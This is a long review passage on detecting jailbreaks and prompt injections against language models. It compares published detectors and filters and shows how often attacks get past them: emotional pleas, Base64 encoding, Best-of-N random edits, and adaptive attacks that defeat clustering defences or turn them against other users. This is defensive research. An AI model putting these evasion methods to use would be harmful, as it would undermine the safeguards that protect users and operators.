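An anomaly detector has little to flag in an emotional plea, because the wording is usually fluent and the subject is ordinary. People write to chatbots about illness, loneliness and money every day.

Changing the training data doesn't solve this problem. A detector trained on messages from distressed people treats distress as normal and may let manipulative pleas through, while one trained without them may flag distress of every kind. A detector that reads hidden states is more likely to separate the two, because it can respond to the request as well as the plea. MTK's good results on persuasive rewrites of harmful requests are encouraging, though they aren't specific to emotion.

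Wang (2026), in *AttackEval*, gives separate results for several emotional tactics. Wang wrote 25 prompts for each of ten kinds of attack on a simulated assistant that should handle only email. The prompts had to pass one of three filters. A keyword filter looks for suspicious phrases. A structural filter adds rules for unusual features, such as encoded text and signs of role play. An intent filter adds further rules for requests unrelated to email and for manipulative language. The table gives the number of prompts, out of 25, that passed each filter:

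| Kind of prompt | Keyword filter | Structural filter | Intent filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress and urgency | 14 | 14 | 11 |
| Flattery and promised rewards | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| Threats | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| Role play as an unrestricted model | 17 | 7 | 3 |
| Encoded or disguised text | 21 | 18 | 19 |

The structural rules stopped ten more role-play prompts than the keyword filter did, but no more of the prompts that used distress or threats. This fits the idea that emotional prompts have no unusual structure to find.

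The evidence is weak, however. With only 25 prompts, 14 passes are consistent with a true pass rate anywhere from about 37% to 73%. Wang counts a prompt as successful if it passes the filter, whether or not a real model would then obey it. The filters are hand-written rules, so an anomaly detector fitted to benign prompts may perform quite differently. The last row is also contradictory, because the intent filter lets more prompts through than the structural filter even though it is supposed to include all of that filter's rules.

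All 250 prompts are attacks, so the test can't measure false alarms. A filter that blocked every mention of distress would get a perfect score on the distress prompts.

### Separating the request from its framing

In *Hiding in Plain Text*, Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) treat a prompt as a goal combined with a framing. In the bookshop customer's plea, the goal is to learn how the novel ends, and the framing is the story about the aunt. Their detector, FrameShield, tries to measure how unusual the framing is, independently of the goal.

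Separating a prompt's goal from its framing requires prompts that share one but not the other. GoalFrameBench is a collection of 6,269 such prompts, made by having GPT-4.1 rewrite existing jailbreaks and harmless requests. A small network trained on these prompts reads the protected model's hidden states and returns two lists of numbers, one for the goal and one for the framing.

Training makes the framing lists similar for prompts with the same framing and different for other prompts. It does this by lowering

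−log[e^(a/τ) / (e^(a/τ) + e^(b₁/τ) + e^(b₂/τ) + …)],

where a is the similarity between two prompts with the same framing, b₁, b₂ and so on are similarities to prompts with other framings, and τ is 0.1. Suppose that a is 0.9 and there is only one other prompt. If its similarity is 0.5, the quantity is about 0.02. If its similarity is also 0.9, the quantity rises to 0.69. The goal lists train in the same way. Two further terms discourage overlap between the lists and make them preserve the information in the original hidden state.

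FrameShield then calculates the average and covariance of the framing lists for about 1,200 benign prompts. It uses these to convert each framing list into new numbers, z₁ to z_d, that are uncorrelated and equally variable among benign prompts. Squared Mahalanobis distance would be the sum of all their squares. FrameShield instead leaves out the first r numbers, which correspond to the directions that account for 80% of the original variation, and calculates

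s = zᵣ₊₁² + … + z_d².

A high score means the framing differs from the average in ways that benign framings seldom do. For example, suppose the framing list has only three uncorrelated numbers, with variances of 8, 1 and 1. The first accounts for 80% of the variation, so FrameShield ignores it. If a prompt differs from the average by 2 in the second number and 3 in the third, its score is 2² + 3² = 13. If benign framings follow a normal distribution, 95% score below about 6, so this prompt would raise an alarm.

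Farzam and colleagues tested two versions on eight open models. One reads the model's last layer. The other reads a layer chosen with the help of 125 benign and 125 harmful prompts. The table gives accuracy, the share of prompts that a detector classifies correctly, averaged over the eight models. JBShield is an earlier detector that also reads the model's internal activity:

| Detector | Mean accuracy | Range | Mean accuracy on new categories of goal | Range |
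|---|---|---|---|---|
| JBShield | 67% | 59–75% | Not tested | Not tested |
| FrameShield, last layer | 73% | 58–82% | 72% | 67–79% |
| FrameShield, chosen layer | 81% | 74–94% | 74% | 59–83% |

A detector that ignored the goal would do equally well on new goals. The last-layer version nearly did on average, but the chosen-layer version fell from 94% to 65% on Qwen2.5 7B. Accuracy alone also doesn't show how many benign prompts a detector flags. On Llama 2 7B, the last-layer version had an accuracy of 58% and an F1 of 0.70. If half of the test prompts were benign, it must have caught nearly all the jailbreaks but also flagged about 80% of the benign prompts, when the threshold was supposed to flag only 5%.

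It is also unclear how much this applies to emotional coercion, because GoalFrameBench has no emotional category. The paper's examples mostly use fiction and professional roles, although one involves a desperate friend. The researchers have not released the full collection, so outsiders can't count its emotional framings.

A detector that measured only framing, even perfectly, would have trouble telling sincere pleas from coercive ones. If two customers both mention a dying aunt, but one asks for the ending and the other for a comforting novel, the detector would have to flag both or neither because the framing is the same. FrameShield's incomplete separation of framing from goal may help here. On Llama 3 8B, the framing explained 22% of the variation in the framing lists, and the goal still explained 18%. Farzam and colleagues deliberately allow some overlap because removing it could discard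 information useful for detection.

### Labelling manipulation

Researchers need labelled examples to test a detector for emotional coercion, even if they can train it without them. These labels are hard to assign. Ackles and Whitson present Stark's categories as a guide to reading, not a scheme for coding messages.

Giarrusso and colleagues tested whether GPT-5 could name the techniques used in 91 successful jailbreaks. On average, it found 22% of the broad families of techniques that the researchers had marked, or 26% when its instructions included their taxonomy. For narrower categories, such as emotional persuasion, it found 14% without the taxonomy and 20% with it. GPT-5 was much better at recognising the conversations as jailbreak attempts, which it had done for most of them.

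The low scores may partly reflect debatable labels, because most attacks combined several techniques. The results also cover every kind of technique, so GPT-5 may be better or worse at recognising emotional coercion in particular. Even if labellers could reliably identify emotional pressure, they could not tell from the text alone whether it was sincere. For example, two customers might send identical messages about an aunt when only one of them has an aunt.

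### Reading the whole conversation

A whole conversation may contain evidence that a single message lacks, such as whether the user mentioned the aunt only after the model refused. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that uses such evidence, built at the security company Zscaler. The detector is a supervised classifier made of two networks. The first turns each message into a list of 768 numbers. The second compares these lists, taking into account their order and who wrote each message, and can also use the representations of individual words.

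This design reduces computation. Treating 24 messages of 256 tokens as one text would require 6,144² ≈ 37.7 million comparisons between tokens in each layer. Processing the messages separately requires 24 × 256² ≈ 1.6 million, and the second network adds relatively few.

The researchers trained the detector on 98,626 conversations, about half of them jailbreaks. In 4,657 of these, the user kept rephrasing a refused request, with emotional appeals among the tactics. The harmless conversations included some that resemble attacks in structure, for example because they are long or gradually become more complicated. The researchers then tested the detector on 14,038 other conversations:

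| Detector | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Zscaler's detector | 92.1% | 2.8% |
| Same design, but with a simple average of the messages | 75.6% | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, reading only the last four messages | 36.2% | 3.4% |

The simple average discards the order of the messages, so its lower score suggests that how a conversation develops is informative. The comparison with Claude is less informative, because Zscaler's detector had trained on many of the kinds of attack in the test. The main results don't include a separate rate for emotional appeals.

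In the training data, a conversation counts as a jailbreak only if manipulation led the model to write something harmful. A conversation in which a distressed user gets a harmless reply counts as safe.

The detector reads only the last 24 messages and at most 256 tokens of each. It would therefore miss the beginning of a relationship that a user built up over a long conversation, and most of a long jailbreak document like the one Ackles and Whitson studied.

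### When the distress is real

Hu and colleagues give one false positive rate for all safe conversations. The rate for people in distress could be higher, because their messages are more like emotional attacks. Even at a rate of 2.8%, most alarms would be false if attackers were rare. If 1,000 people sent distressed messages to a chatbot and ten of them were attackers, a detector with the rates in Zscaler's test would flag about nine attackers and 28 sincere people.

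The effect on those 28 people depends on how the system responds. A blocked message is a nuisance for a bookshop customer, but a refusal that treats distress as manipulation could be much worse for someone in crisis, and might discourage them from asking anyone else for help. A suspended account could also cut them off from a service they rely on. A company that runs a general chatbot should therefore measure false alarms on distressed users separately.

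GoalFrameBench combines the same framings with harmful and harmless goals. Researchers could test detectors in a similar way by attaching the same emotional pleas to harmful and harmless requests and counting the errors on each. A detector that responds only to emotion would flag both groups equally often.

A company can also limit the harm from false alarms by treating emotional pressure only as a reason to check a conversation more closely. It would then decide whether to block based on the request or the answer. In the bookshop, the model could keep the ending secret, express sympathy about the aunt and suggest another novel to read to her.

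## How can a detector keep up with attacks that change form?

A detector that recognises one version of a polymorphic attack may miss the next, and an attacker can send thousands of versions and needs only one to pass. Defenders can try to undo the changes, test whether small edits to a prompt stop the attack from working, look for groups of related requests, or keep retraining the detector. These methods work much better against random variants than against ones designed to evade them. Most also require extra computation or cause more false alarms.

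### From viruses to prompts

Traditional antivirus programs identify known malicious code by its signature, such as a search pattern that matches the bytes in one malicious file (*Command & Control*, 2014). A virus can escape its signature by changing those bytes without changing what it does. A polymorphic virus does this by encrypting its code and giving each new generation a different decryption routine. *Evading network-level emulation* (Bania, 2009) names 1260, also known as Chameleon, as the first polymorphic virus. By 2014, the antivirus company Kaspersky was detecting over 170,000 new malicious samples a day, which *Command & Control* attributes largely to polymorphism.

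Some malware receives a newly altered version of itself from the attacker's server each time it makes contact. According to *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025), even advanced programs that rewrite malware often follow fixed rules. Prompts are easier to vary because a language model can paraphrase or translate a request in many ways, and a short script can encode it or make random edits.

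Anomaly detectors need no signatures, which seems to suit them to attacks that change form, but attackers can still evade them. *Polymorphic Blending Attacks* (2006) showed that attackers could shape their traffic to match what a network anomaly detector classified as normal. *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* (2020) still cites the technique as a way to evade detectors that inspect the contents of traffic. Fluent jailbreaks that pass a perplexity filter exploit the same weakness.

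### Why repetition favours the attacker

Suppose that each variant of an attack has a probability p of passing the detector, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of N variants passes is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p = 1% and N = 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%. The table shows how it changes with the detector's miss rate and the number of attempts:

| Chance that one variant passes | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
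|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | More than 99.9% | More than 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | More than 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

If a detector misses a tenth as many attacks, the attacker therefore only needs to make ten times as many attempts, which may take little effort if the attacks are automated.

Real attempts are not independent. Variants of one request share a meaning and often some wording, so a detector that catches one will probably catch others. Suppose that half of all harmful requests can never pass, while variants of the other half pass 2% of the time. The average pass rate is still 1%, but the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) ≈ 43%. But an attacker who learns from each failure will do better on later attempts, so a formula that assumes independence will understate that attacker's chance of success.

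Best-of-N jailbreaking is an automated attack that makes random edits to a request, such as changes in capitalisation, until one version works. *Defense Against the Dark Prompts* (Armstrong, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) repeated the attack on Llama 3 8B, using 5,000 versions of each of 159 harmful requests. Only 26,946 of the 795,000 versions succeeded, or 3.4%, but 100 independent attempts at that rate would have a 97% chance of at least one success. In the original study, trying 10,000 versions of each request got answers to 89% of requests from GPT-4o and 78% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

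### Decoding the text first

Normalization converts a prompt to a standard form before the detector reads it. The system might decode the text, correct odd spellings or translate it into English. If a bookshop customer used Morse code to ask for the ending, the detector would receive the question in plain English.

In *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), Yang, Fu and colleagues disguised each of 100 harmful requests in three ways. LlamaGuard caught 72% of the plain requests, 50% when a template surrounded them, 20% when computer code did, and 12% when they were in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. Decoding the Base64 perfectly would recover the original requests, so LlamaGuard's detection rate should return to 72%. Decoding would help less with the template, because much of it is already readable English.

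A system can also replace words in the prompt with synonyms or divide the text into tokens differently, which can break an attack that depends on exact wording. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (2026) describes early tests in which these simple steps worked well and attackers found it hard to adapt, because searching for new attack text took so much computation. Computation is less of an obstacle now that language models can write fluent variants quickly. In Xin and colleagues' tests, an automated attack adapted to a moderation filter in an average of about three rounds.

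Rewriting also affects ordinary users, such as a customer who asks for comments on a poem and needs the model to read the exact words. The system could give the rewritten copy to the detector and the original to the model, but then the rewriting would no longer disrupt an attack that the detector missed. Decoding, meanwhile, only works on encodings the system can recognise.

### Comparing the answers to altered copies

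*JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes several altered copies of a prompt, sends them all to the model and measures how much the answers differ. Like Gradient Cuff, it relies on the tendency of small changes to stop an attack from working. Because JailGuard changes the prompt itself, rather than the numbers that represent it inside the model as Gradient Cuff does, it also works on models that a company can reach only through another firm's service.

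Suppose JailGuard makes eight altered copies of a jailbreak aimed at the bookshop's model. The model reveals the ending in reply to three copies and refuses the other five. Of the 28 pairs of answers, 3 × 5 = 15 disagree. Eight copies of a question about opening hours should all get the same answer, so no pairs would disagree. JailGuard measures the differences between answers more finely than this count does, and flags the prompt if the result exceeds a threshold. A jailbreak that still worked in all eight copies would pass.

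JailGuard has 18 methods of altering text and images, and combines three of them by default. In tests on 11,000 items that included 15 types of jailbreak and prompt injection, its accuracy was 86.14% on text and 82.90% on images, about 12 percentage points better than the best earlier detector in each case. The paper gives accuracy on benign prompts only as "over 80%", so the false positive rate could be almost 20%. Some false alarms are likely when a prompt has many good answers, such as a request for a bedtime story, which could produce a different story each time.

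The method needs four to eight extra answers for every prompt, although using four instead of eight did not lower accuracy much. Its settings also depend on the model and the attacks used to choose them. The researchers recommend adjusting the settings for each system and warn that the method may perform worse on new attacks.

### Evaluating the same prompt several times

DATDP, Armstrong and colleagues' defence against Best-of-N jailbreaking, checks each prompt repeatedly without altering it. A language model judges whether the prompt is dangerous to answer or is meant to trick the model. Because the verdict can vary between readings, the system asks 5 times with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or 25 times with Llama 3 8B. Each "yes" adds 2 to the score and each "no" subtracts 1. The system blocks the prompt if the total is positive, which takes at least 2 "yes" verdicts out of 5, or 9 out of 25.

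Repetition can reduce both kinds of error. Suppose that the evaluator says "yes" to an attack 70% of the time and to a benign prompt 5% of the time. If the five readings are independent, the chance of at least two "yes" verdicts is

1 − 0.3⁵ − 5 × 0.7 × 0.3⁴ ≈ 97% for the attack, and

1 − 0.95⁵ − 5 × 0.05 × 0.95⁴ ≈ 2% for the benign prompt.

The gain is smaller if the evaluator makes the same mistake every time.

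Armstrong and colleagues tested the system on several sets of prompts:

| Prompts | Blocked with Claude | Blocked with Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,045 successful jailbreaks from the original study | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 successful jailbreaks from the repeat study | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| 159 harmful requests without edits | 100% | 98.7% |
| 250 normal prompts | 0% | 0.4% |

The second row contains jailbreaks that had worked on Llama itself, yet Llama could usually recognise these prompts as dangerous when asked to judge them. The random edits may have helped by making the prompts look suspicious. The researchers estimate that the defence makes this kind of jailbreaking about 500 times harder.

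A 500-fold reduction still leaves some risk when an attacker can make many attempts. If 3.4% of versions work on Llama and 0.2% of those also pass the evaluator, each version has about a 0.007% chance of success. If attempts are independent, 5,000 versions would have a 29% chance of producing at least one success. The test also used prompts selected for their effect on the answering model, so it doesn't show how well the evaluator would resist an attacker who searched for prompts that work against both.

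The false-alarm results come from only 250 normal prompts. With one false alarm, the true rate for Llama could be as high as about 2%, and it would probably be higher for harmless questions that contain alarming words.

### Looking for groups of related requests

JailGuard and DATDP judge each prompt separately, even if the same attacker has just sent a thousand similar ones. A stateful detector compares each request with earlier ones. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) introduced this approach for image classifiers, which attackers can fool by sending many slightly different versions of an image. The detector stores a list of numbers for each image, measures how close each new image is to its nearest stored neighbours, and raises an alarm after a series of near-copies. However, *Blacklight* (2020) found that this detector caught only a small share of the images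 in an attack, partly because it cleared its memory after each alarm. An attacker with several accounts could therefore continue.

Text makes the problem harder. Two paraphrases may share few words, so the detector has to compare meanings. Innocent users also often send similar requests. For example, hundreds of bookshop customers may ask about opening hours on the same day.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, built a detector to catch attackers who split a harmful task into innocent-looking questions. It keeps up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts and asks a language model to judge them together. Judging the prompts together raised AUROC from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama 3 70B, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with a fine-tuned LlamaGuard. False alarms rose considerably when harmful prompts made up a small share of an attacker's messages.

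Tracking each user also fails if attackers open new accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that instead groups requests from all accounts. It detected cyberattacks spread over several accounts about 30% earlier than a standard monitor, though this advantage shrank as benign traffic grew. It added almost no delay for about 99% of traffic. During two months of testing by people trying to defeat it, the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers reused variants of the same attack across accounts.

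Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, tested this design against automated attacks that keep revising a prompt. It works as follows:

1. Convert each prompt to an embedding.
2. Add the prompt to the most similar existing group, or start a new group if none is similar enough.
3. When a group reaches five prompts, ask a language model whether the prompts look like an attack when read together.
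4. If they do, block every later prompt that joins the group.

The researchers used 35 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful if it found a version that the defence allowed. They did not check whether a model would then answer it:

| | Each prompt judged separately | Groups judged as well |
|---|---|---|
| Success of Boundary Point Jailbreaking | 77% | 0% |
| Success of PAIR | 80% | 9% |
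| Benign traffic blocked | 0.35% | 3.5% |

Grouping stopped almost all of these attacks, but it blocked ten times as much benign traffic. Blocking a group also blocks innocent people who ask about the same subject. If many disguised requests for the detective novel's ending formed a group, a customer who asked whether the ending was too frightening for a child might be blocked too.

Sabolić and colleagues also tested attacks adapted to the grouping, and these succeeded for 97% to 100% of the requests. In one experiment, an attacker who controlled 0.1% of traffic turned the defence against other users, raising the share of benign prompts blocked by about five percentage points. Stateful detection is useful against standard automated attacks, but a company that relied on it would need to watch for sudden rises in blocked traffic.

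### How quickly detectors age

A company can train its detector in advance against a generator of new disguises, as Qi and colleagues did, but attackers will eventually use techniques that the generator did not produce. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *JailbreaksOverTime*, using about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts dated from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

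Weekly retraining prevented most of this decline, even without new human labels. The detector labelled the latest prompts itself, and the researchers retrained it on those labels along with the earlier data. This works when attacks change slowly, because the detector still recognises a slightly altered jailbreak, and retraining on it helps the detector recognise the next small change. If a jailbreak changes too much at once, the detector labels it benign, and retraining then reinforces the mistake.

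The amount of labelled data at the start made a large difference. The table gives the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.3%:

| Retraining | First month labelled by people | First week labelled by people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9% | 95.5% |
| Weekly, using the detector's own labels | 99.8% | 97.3% |
| Weekly, using human labels | 99.8% | 99.8% |

The self-labelling detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, even at a false positive rate of 0.1%, when it had a month of human labels and was retrained weekly. When it had a week of labels and was retrained monthly, it scored 95.6%, which was no better in practice than a detector that was never retrained.

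These results probably overstate how well self-labelling works. Piet and colleagues built most of the collection by sampling repeatedly from 76 jailbreak templates on a public website, choosing popular or rising ones more often, and inserting a different harmful request each time. The detector therefore had many chances to learn each template. It would have fewer such chances against an attacker who rewrote the whole prompt every time.

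The researchers built a second system, which ignores wording, to detect jailbreaks that look completely new. When the model gives a harmful answer, the system separates the harmful request from the text around it. It combines that text with ten other harmful requests and tries the combinations on a small model. If the answers contain at least five different kinds of harm, the surrounding text is probably a reusable jailbreak.

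This system caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that produced harmful answers, with a false positive rate of 1%. It was less accurate than the retrained detector on familiar jailbreaks but much better on GCG and AutoDAN, two automated attacks missing from the collection. Among prompts that produced harmful answers, it caught 79% of GCG attacks and 51% of AutoDAN attacks, compared with 14% and 10% for the retrained detector. It acts only after the model has answered, so it can't stop an attack from succeeding the first time. Its main use would be to find new attacks for people to review and add to the training data.

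### Learning from unusual prompts

Yang and colleagues designed AdaptiveGuard to detect new jailbreaks before the model answers. It combines a supervised classifier, built on the small language model GPT-2, with an anomaly check. The check calculates the Mahalanobis distance from a prompt's hidden state to the average for safe prompts and to the average for plainly unsafe ones. If both distances exceed the same threshold, the system treats the prompt as out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in its main training data. It then trains the classifier to recognise the prompt as unsafe.

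To avoid damaging what the classifier already knows, the system uses LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. For a table of weights W, the updated version is

W + B × A,

where B and A are much narrower tables. If W has 768 rows and 768 columns, it contains 589,824 numbers. With the width of 32 that the researchers chose, B and A together contain only 49,152.

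The 96% accuracy that the paper reports for detecting new jailbreaks is an F1 score. In a test on 1,050 jailbreaks of ten types and 954 ordinary prompts, the system flagged 95.5% of the jailbreaks, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks. These rates imply that it flagged about 33 of the ordinary prompts, or 3.5%.

The test may have been fairly easy. The main training data included only prompts of fewer than 100 characters, so the check may partly detect length, and a long but harmless message could look out-of-distribution. The system also learned what unusual prompts look like from 17,176 jailbreaks in another collection, so it is not a pure anomaly detector.

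When learning from new jailbreaks one at a time, AdaptiveGuard typically reached its best detection rate in two updates, although one type of attack took 38. LlamaGuard typically took four updates with the same procedure. AdaptiveGuard kept an F1 of 85% on ordinary safe and unsafe prompts, compared with 80% for the larger version of LlamaGuard. When Yang and colleagues updated a single classifier on all ten attacks in turn, it caught every test example of each attack after learning that attack. Base64 and translation into Zulu took the most updates to learn.

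However, the researchers updated the classifier only with real jailbreaks that the anomaly check had correctly flagged. In use, the check would also flag unusual harmless prompts. At the error rates above, a company that received 10 jailbreaks among 10,000 prompts would get about 10 correct flags and 350 false ones. Labeling all the flagged prompts as unsafe would train the classifier to block harmless ones, so people or another system would have to review them first. The two-update result also comes from test prompts that used the same technique as the training examples. It shows that the classifier can learn a new disguise quickly, but doesn't establish whether it can keep up with an attacker who changes the disguise every time.

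*From static to adaptive* (2025) describes another system that learns after deployment. It stores signatures of past attacks in a memory bank to recognise known patterns quickly, and uses several cooperating AI agents to handle new ones.

### Varying the defender's prompt

A defense can change form too. *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* presents polymorphic prompt assembling, which aims to prevent prompt injections rather than detect them. The application places each user's text between two markers and tells the model to ignore any instructions inside them. If the markers are always the same, an attacker can learn them and write text that appears to come from outside them. The application therefore picks a pair of markers at random for each request.

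If there are n pairs and an attack with the wrong markers succeeds with probability p, an attacker who knows the full list and guesses one pair succeeds with probability

1/n + ((n − 1)/n) × p.

This assumes that a correct guess always works. The researchers made 84 pairs with an average p of at most 5%, which gives a probability of about 6.1%. An unlimited supply of equally good markers would lower that only to 5%, so making the markers harder to ignore matters more than making them harder to guess. In tests with 1,200 attack prompts, just under 2% of attacks succeeded on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, about 4% on DeepSeek-V3 and about 8% on Llama 3.

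Another weakness of a fixed list is that an attacker may be able to reuse a pair that leaks in one answer. *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* (Dorzhiev and Liu, 2026) describes a method that creates a new pair for every request. In a test on Llama 3.3 70B, with 100 attempts per method, this reduced the success rate of one disguised, urgent-sounding injection from 0.88 to 0.38. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the rate fell from 0.45 to 0.38, a difference that could be due to chance.

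Unpredictability probably doesn't explain the large drop on Llama. The attack used the same text every time, and no markers leaked during these runs. By the formula above, removing the chance of a correct guess should lower the success rate by only about one percentage point. The new markers also have a different design, with long borders and the labels "BEGIN" and "END", which the original study found to be especially effective, so Llama may follow them better. Testing one fixed pair in the new style would show whether changing the markers helps.

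Dorzhiev and Liu also ran three existing detectors on their attacks. PromptGuard missed 4 of 15, including the injection that still succeeded 38% of the time with the new markers. ProtectAI's detector missed one and flagged none of 20 benign prompts. Deepset's detector caught all 15 attacks but flagged 6 of the benign prompts. The researchers recommend combining new markers with the ProtectAI detector, though 20 benign prompts are too few to show that its false positive rate is low.

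## Why do good test scores fail to carry over to real use?

Most tests of detectors use about as many attacks as benign prompts and take both from public collections. In real traffic, attacks are rare, and ordinary users write many things that the collections lack. As a result, most of a detector's alarms can be false even if its test scores are excellent. If its designer raises the threshold for flagging prompts to prevent false alarms, the detector may miss whole types of attack, even when nobody is trying to evade it.

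### When attacks are rare

Suppose a chat service receives a million prompts, of which 1,000 are attacks. A detector with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5% flags 0.95 × 1,000 = 950 attacks and 0.05 × 999,000 = 49,950 benign prompts, so fewer than 2% of the prompts it flags are attacks.

If a share π of all prompts are attacks, the share of alarms that are right is

(TPR × π) / (TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π)).

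When π is small, lowering the FPR helps much more than raising the TPR. In this example, raising the TPR to 100% would increase the share of alarms that are correct only from 1.9% to 2.0%, while lowering the FPR to 0.1% would increase it to 49%.

However, a stricter threshold also catches fewer attacks. The table takes the rates that Zhang and colleagues measured for MTK against GCG attacks and applies them to the same million prompts:

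| FPR | TPR | Attacks flagged | Benign prompts flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 93% | 930 | 49,950 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 74% | 740 | 9,990 | 6.9% |
| 0.1% | 19% | 190 | 999 | 16% |

Even at the strictest threshold, about five in six alarms are false, and 810 attacks get through. A company can accept a high FPR if an alarm only sends the prompt to a slower check, as in Anthropic's two-stage system. A detector that blocks prompts by itself needs a very low FPR, and its TPR at that FPR shows its value better than its AUROC does.

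### How a high AUROC can hide missed attacks

AUROC covers every possible threshold, including many that no company would use. If every attack scores higher than 94% of benign prompts and lower than the other 6%, the AUROC is a high 0.94. But a threshold that flags only 5% of benign prompts lies above all the attacks, so the TPR is zero.

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, found almost exactly this. They tested MTK and three other detectors that read a model's internal activity, using 12 sets of jailbreaks on four models. One set, SAA, adds optimised text to the end of a request. On Llama 2, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 against SAA, but it caught only 11% of the attacks at an actual FPR of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. On Llama 3, it had an AUROC of 0.918 but caught 0.2% of the attacks with a threshold meant to give an FPR of 5%.

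The next table averages the results over all 12 sets. It compares MTK with a plain linear classifier that the researchers trained on the hidden states of MTK's own reference prompts, which include no jailbreaks:

| Model | MTK: AUROC | MTK: TPR at 5% FPR | MTK: TPR at 1% FPR | Linear: AUROC | Linear: TPR at 5% FPR | Linear: TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.935 | 57% | 13% | 0.950 | 71% | 36% |
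| Llama 3 8B | 0.962 | 74% | 17% | 0.938 | 68% | 42% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.943 | 61% | 16% | 0.881 | 51% | 29% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.912 | 55% | 37% | 0.889 | 40% | 19% |

On Llama 3 and Mistral, MTK had the higher AUROC, but the linear classifier caught about twice as many attacks at an FPR of 1%. A company that chose by AUROC would pick the weaker detector at that FPR. The 42% in the table is the best average that any of the four detectors achieved at a 1% FPR.

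A detector with a low average score can also be useful. A perplexity filter had a mean AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.60, yet it caught every SAA attack on three of the four models at a false positive rate of about 1%. It could catch attacks that MTK misses, though its false alarms would add to MTK's.

### Thresholds and reference prompts

Designers usually set a detector's threshold on a curated collection of harmless prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold to flag 5% of prompts from one such collection, Dolly, then ran the detector on harmless prompts from real chatbot users. It flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of them, depending on the model. Because the threshold was set on only 200 prompts, chance alone could have raised the rate to about 9%, but not to 27%. Thresholds set on Dolly also produced too many false alarms on a second collection of real conversations, in 19 of 20 combinations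 of detector and model.

When the researchers reset the threshold on real users' prompts, the FPR returned to about 5%, but MTK's average TPR fell from 96.5% to 57% on Llama 2 and from 93% to 74% on Llama 3. Much of the original detection rate on Llama 2 therefore depended on a threshold that flagged nearly a quarter of real users' harmless prompts.

A detector's results also depend on the reference prompts it compares inputs against. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's 800 harmful reference prompts with prompts built like SAA attacks. On Llama 3, this raised the TPR against SAA from 0.2% to 100% and lowered the average for the other 11 sets from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, the same change lowered the TPR against SAA from 44% to 32% and the average for the other sets from 47% to less than 10%. A company that fixes one gap this way has to retest the detector against every other kind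 of attack.

### Harmless prompts that look unusual

People have many innocent reasons to write something unusual. The best-studied case is pseudo-malicious prompts, such as Zhang and colleagues' example "How to make a bomb-shaped cake?"

They set each detector's threshold to flag about 5% of ordinary prompts and then tested it on pseudo-malicious ones. Several of the detectors appear in earlier comparisons. Of the others, SaP defines a safe region of hidden states and flags whatever falls outside it, while HSF is a small classifier that reads the last layer. GradSafe works out how the model's weights would have to change to make it comply, and compares this with the pattern for known harmful requests. The researchers also retrained the seven rival detectors with some pseudo-malicious prompts labelled as benign. The TPRs are for GCG attacks:

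| Detector | TPR | FPR: ordinary prompts | FPR: pseudo-malicious prompts | TPR after retraining | FPR on pseudo-malicious prompts after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 95% | 5% | 2% | Not retrained | Not retrained |
| SaP | 73% | 4% | 3% | 41% | 1% |
| SmoothLLM | 95% | 6% | 4% | 81% | 2% |
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 5% | 6% | 80% | 4% |
| GradSafe | 71% | 4% | 9% | 67% | 8% |
| Gradient Cuff | 90% | 5% | 12% | 85% | 8% |
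| HSF | 38% | 5% | 32% | 23% | 27% |
| SelfDefend | 99% | 4% | 55% | 99% | 26% |

SelfDefend, which asks another language model for a verdict, caught the most attacks but flagged more than half of the pseudo-malicious prompts. MTK flagged only 2%, partly because the pseudo-malicious prompts in its reference bank came from OR-Bench, which also supplied those in the test. Comparing MTK with the retrained rivals is therefore fairer. In that comparison, SaP and SmoothLLM matched or beat MTK's 2% but caught fewer attacks.

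Other harmless material can cause more trouble. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained a linear classifier on the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B, using 18 collections of attacks and benign prompts. He left out one collection at a time and tested the classifier on it. These are the false positive rates for five harmless collections:

| Collection left out of training | FPR |
|---|---|
| Business emails from the company Enron | 17.4% |
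| 10k_prompts, a set of varied requests | 7.6% |
| SoftAge, which includes programming questions | 4.9% |
| OpenOrca | 2.0% |
| Dolly | 0.4% |

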